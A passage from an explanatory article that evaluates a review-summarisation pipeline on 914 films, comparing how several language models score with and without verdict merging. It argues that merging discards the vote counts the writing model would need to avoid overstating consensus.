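The researchers tested the pipeline on 914 films with an average of 94 reviews each. For comparison, they had the same models combine the reviews while writing, a method called Fusion-of-N. GPT-4.1 scored the summaries out of 10 for how well they conveyed the prevalence of opinions and the contrast between them.

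| Writing model | Prevalence, from reviews | Prevalence, after merging | Contrast, from reviews | Contrast, after merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 6.8 | 6.2 | 6.7 | 5.1 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | 6.7 | 6.9 | 6.4 | 6.7 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 6.9 | 6.8 | 6.7 | 6.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 3.5 | 7.0 | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 1.3 | 6.6 | 1.2 | 6.4 |

Merging substantially improved the Llama models' scores, made little difference to the Qwen models' and lowered GPT-5's. The verdicts contain less information than the reviews, but this can't fully explain GPT-5's decline, because the other models wrote from the same verdicts and scored higher. The researchers also inspected summaries of 50 films themselves and saw much the same pattern, though they had chosen films on which the methods' scores clearly differed. These results give a company that already uses a strong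 model little reason to merge. A better reason is that an engineer can inspect the verdicts and see where an error arose.

The pipeline also discards the counts it would need to prevent overclaiming. In the version tested, merging is nearly the same as majority voting, although the paper presents it as an alternative. The software adds up disagreement separately for each aspect, so choosing the verdict that more critics share on each aspect always gives the lowest total. A narrow majority therefore produces the same verdict as a unanimous one, and only an exact tie gives a different value.

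This procedure would reduce the 12 timetable posts, nine of them angry, to one negative verdict. The writing model's input would then contain no sign that anyone disagreed, so the model could easily write that passengers are furious.

The tally exists until the merging step, so keeping it would be easy. The software could pass on "performances: 48 positive, 36 negative, 10 not mentioned" instead of "performances: positive". It could also insert the numbers into the finished sentence, so the model couldn't miscopy them. The "not mentioned" count matters as much as the other two, because the pipeline now leaves out critics who don't mention an aspect, and a verdict based on four reviews looks the same as one based on 94.
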